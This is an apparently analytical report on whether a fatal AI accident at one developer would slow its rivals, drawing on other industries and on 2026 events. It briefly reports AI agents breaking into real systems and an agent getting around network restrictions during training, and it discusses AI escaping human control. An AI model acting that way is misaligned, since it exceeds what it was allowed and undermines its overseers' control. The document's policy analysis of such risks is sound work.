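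The summer's incidents do not seem to have made it hard for AI developers to raise money. Anthropic's record listing in November came less than four months after it disclosed its first break-ins, and its shares rose on the first day of trading. This doesn't show whether Anthropic benefited from OpenAI's trouble, or whether investors would have paid even more if the incidents had not happened.

Another reason July share prices are hard to use is that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model only days before OpenAI's disclosure. Investors were therefore reacting to a new competitor at about the same time.

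An event study would also tend to underestimate contagion between AI companies, because it subtracts the movement of the whole market, and roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios. Suppose a scare lowers all AI-related shares by 5% and leaves the others unchanged, so that the market falls by 2%. For a rival with a β of 1.5, the expected return is −3%, so the study would show an abnormal return of only −2%, although the scare caused the whole 5% loss. Comparing the rival with companies that have little to do with AI would give a better estimate.

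## Would a fatal accident at one AI developer slow the others?

No AI failure so far is a clear case of a fatal accident, so a forecast has to rely on what happened in other industries, where six conditions affected whether an accident slowed a company's rivals.

| Condition | Rivals gained or carried on | Rivals suffered or gained little |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of products | Kite's cancer therapy had a better record than Juno's | Celebrex worked in the same way as Vioxx |
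| Knowledge of the cause | The FDA judged Rezulin more toxic than its rivals | Baidu didn't disclose why its robotaxis had stopped |
| Ease of switching | Propulsid's patients could take other heartburn drugs | Airlines leaving Boeing faced years in Airbus's queue |
| Spare capacity | Drug makers could produce more pills within months | Airbus had almost no planes to spare |
| Regulators' response | California suspended only Cruise | China stopped issuing permits to all robotaxi companies |
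| Funding | Solid raised new money after the deaths at Sarepta | Money for gene therapy reportedly dried up after Jesse Gelsinger's death |

For AI, rivalry between the United States and China is a seventh.

### How similar are rival models, and who could find the cause?

Frontier models have more in common than Cruise's and Waymo's software did. Trout points out that developers still rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Models also share dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Rivals differ more in how they monitor users, whom they sell to and what they let agents do.

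After an accident, investigators would need to know what the AI did and why. Logs can quickly show what it did. Anthropic, for example, took only days to search its test records in July 2026. But someone has to think to check the logs, and *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that most of the break-ins by AI agents had happened months before the developers noticed them.

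The second question is much harder. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting frontier AI, compares AI failures with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

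Officials may not need a full explanation, though. The FDA was able to single out Juno's trial because patients in similar trials weren't dying of the same thing. Researchers could likewise test rival models on the task that ended in a death and count how often each fails. That might take days, and the result could clear or implicate the rivals.

### Can a regulator halt one model, or all of them?

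The US government has already forced one developer to withdraw its newest models, though no accident had occurred. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to comply.

The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had found it, according to MLex (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the demonstration revealed only minor, known software flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about shared weaknesses is plausible.

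The restriction soon affected a rival. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models by 1 July and cleared OpenAI's for a broad launch about a week later. Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for just under three weeks, and OpenAI's full launch was delayed by about two weeks.

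The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now control releases without explicit authority from Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about licensing. The president's order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review of up to 30 days, and its framework was still unpublished in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

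Unclear rules make it harder to predict who would gain from an accident. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. A developer's relations with the White House might then matter as much as its safety record.

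European officials have clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions. The office can also make a company's promises legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* These powers apply to one provider at a time, so stopping every model would probably require a separate case against each developer.

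### Could customers move to a rival?

A member of the public can switch to another company's chatbot within minutes, but a business has to reconnect its agents to the new model and test them again, which could take weeks or months. Trout also argues that businesses can hardly foresee the effects of using an AI system widely, while ordinary users can read reviews and see published error rates. So the customers with the most to lose from a dangerous agent may be the least able to tell whether a rival's agent is safer.

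If officials halt only a developer's newest model, the developer can still offer the previous one, so many customers wouldn't need to switch to a rival. Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, stayed available throughout the June order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Rivals may also lack the computing power to take on more customers, as Moonshot AI did when it had to turn away new subscribers. A larger developer could probably absorb a small competitor's customers, but probably not OpenAI's. Unlike Airbus, an AI developer could add capacity quickly by taking computing power away from research.

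### Money and China

AI companies depend on many of the same investors, and Axios reports that a record third of American wealth is in shares linked to AI. A scare could therefore make funding more expensive for every developer at once. Biotech investors could back Solid after the deaths at Sarepta because Solid's therapy used a different viral shell, but AI investors would find it harder to name a comparable difference between two frontier models. But Trout thinks the government might rescue an industry it considers vital to the economy or national security, which would give investors a reason to stay.

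Competition with China makes a general slowdown less likely, but it hasn't protected individual companies from government action. An earlier draft of the June order would reportedly have asked developers to share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. President Trump withdrew that draft on 21 May, reportedly because it might put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Ten days after he signed a weaker version, his administration forced Anthropic's models offline.

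China might not race ahead during an American pause, either. Bensinger and Seetharaman describe Chinese proposals for security assessments and outside testing, and China stopped its own robotaxi companies from expanding for three months. But a brief restriction on robotaxis is weak evidence that China would hold back AI research.

### Slower sales, slower releases and slower research

An accident can reduce a developer's sales, delay its new models or slow its internal research, and any of these can happen without the others. Boeing had little use for a grounded 737 MAX, but an AI developer can keep using a model it isn't allowed to sell. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. A developer banned from releasing such a model would still have one of its best research tools. Just Security considers it possible that a model would never reach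 the public and stay with the government and a few "trusted partners".

An accident can also raise a rival's sales while slowing its research, because both need computing power. Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units of computing power and use 50 to serve customers and 50 for research. After an accident at A, customers who use 20 of A's units in total move to B. B now has 30 units left for research, 40% less than before, while A has 70. In the longer run this would probably reverse, since B can buy more computing power with its new revenue and A may have to cut back.

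The effect also depends on where the accident happens. Officials will want to stop sales if a product kills a customer, while the developer has a reason to stop training if an agent escapes during training. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused training of its newest model after an agent got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot, according to *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("With Frequent Loss-of-Control Incidents, Does AI Development Need to Slow Down?", 2026) in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The pause was at the company that had the incident, so it doesn't show that any rival slowed its research.

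### Three hypothetical accidents

The forecasts in the table are judgments based on the conditions above, and they concern rivals, not the company that had the accident.

| Accident | Rivals' sales | Rivals' releases | Rivals' research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death, traced to one product | Little change or a small gain (fairly high confidence) | Little change (high confidence) | No change (high confidence) |
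| An agent disables a hospital or power system and kills several people | Fewer sales of agents (moderate confidence) | Delays of weeks or months (moderate confidence) | Brief interruptions for checks (low confidence) |
| Mass casualties | Large losses at first (moderate confidence) | A halt for the most capable models (moderate confidence) | Could slow down or speed up (very low confidence) |

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to combine two medicines and the user dies. The conversation log would show the advice, and rivals could check within hours whether their own chatbots give it. Customers could easily leave, but most would have little reason to. Officials and courts could deal with that company alone or require new warnings from every developer.

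The forecast is fairly secure because the lawsuits over suicides have not stopped OpenAI's revenue from growing or developers from releasing models. It would be less secure if the company hid the log. Officials might then treat the company as California treated Cruise, and rivals could gain more.

Suppose an agent testing a network's defences gets into a power company's controls and causes a blackout in which several hospital patients die. The government would very probably take the model offline, since it did so in June over a jailbreak that hurt nobody. Rivals would struggle to present themselves as safe, because agents from three developers have already broken into real systems.

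Hospitals and power companies would probably switch off agents from every supplier until they knew which were dangerous. They could return to human staff and older software for many tasks, so the business wouldn't necessarily go to a rival. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* predicts that a major AI-enabled breach would revive the debate about mandatory review, which would delay every developer's releases.

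Rivals would search their own records and perhaps stop their riskiest tests, as Anthropic did in July. They would have less reason to stop training, unless they found the same behaviour during training. Much would also depend on who was blamed. If a contractor had connected the agent to the wrong network, officials might focus on how companies run tests rather than on the models.

**Mass casualties.** If terrorists killed thousands of people with a virus that one company's model had helped them design, other developers would struggle to argue that their own models couldn't have helped. Establishing how much the AI had contributed could take years, and officials would be under enormous pressure to restrict all the most capable models before then.

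A halt would still be incomplete, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and a recall can't retrieve those copies. Investors might abandon the whole sector, although a government that wanted AI for defence could replace some of their money.

Any prediction of the effect on research is close to a guess. Governments might stop the research, or take it over and speed it up to develop vaccines and detect the next attack. They would have less reason to speed it up if the AI itself had escaped human control and killed people. None of the earlier industries offers a good precedent, because speeding up an aircraft programme, for example, was never a plausible way to prevent the next crash.

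### Would a disaster act as a warning shot?

In this debate, a warning shot is a disaster that alarms people enough to make them restrain AI while they still can. Trout expects an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to damage the whole industry. The best support for this is the history of nuclear power, where fear spread far beyond the company responsible. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and nuclear accidents abroad strengthened successful campaigns against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland. Outsiders know even less about how an AI model works than about how a reactor does, so they have little basis for treating careful companies differently.

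Nuclear power is a better guide to what might happen to AI's reputation after an accident than to what might happen to its research. Electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead of building reactors. A new reactor also needed official permission and years of construction, so a government could slow the industry by not approving new plants. AI research needs no such permit. Data centres do need local approval, but Trump backs their rapid expansion despite objections from communities, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

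*If Anyone Builds It* gives the main argument against relying on a warning shot. An AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and developers could then blame the terrorist who tricked it into helping, or say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Rivals could also blame the company and say that they would have been more careful, since the developer that takes the fatal risk, out of many, is likely to be among those that most underestimated it.

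The supplement also cites COVID-19. Some experts thought the virus might have escaped from a laboratory, yet governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous.

The events of summer 2026 partly answer this question. The break-ins killed nobody and came from systems far too weak to take over the world, but they helped lead the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to call for slower development. People can evidently draw conclusions about future AI from the failures of current AI. However, the companies kept releasing models even as their leaders called for restraint.

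Others expect a disaster to make countries race harder. In September Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that slowing down would only help China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, urged them to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The White House accord followed two weeks later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

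This is strong evidence about how the administration responds to incidents that kill nobody, but weaker evidence about how it would respond to a disaster. The June order against Anthropic shows that officials will set aside the race with China when a danger seems immediate, at least for one company and a few weeks. A disaster that killed thousands of Americans would also make it politically harder to call the danger a hoax.

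Legislators' preparations may matter as much as the disaster itself. If Anyone Builds It notes that the United States invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq hadn't carried out the attacks. Similarly, politicians who already want to stop dangerous AI research could use an accident to justify stopping it, even if the accident involved a much weaker system.

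A small example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill would apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model above a certain size, and the fine for defying an emergency order could reach $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

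Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill's release to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the incident brought attention to a bill that its sponsors had already written. That attention wasn't enough to pass the bill quickly, and by mid-September Congress had made little progress on any bill to regulate AI.
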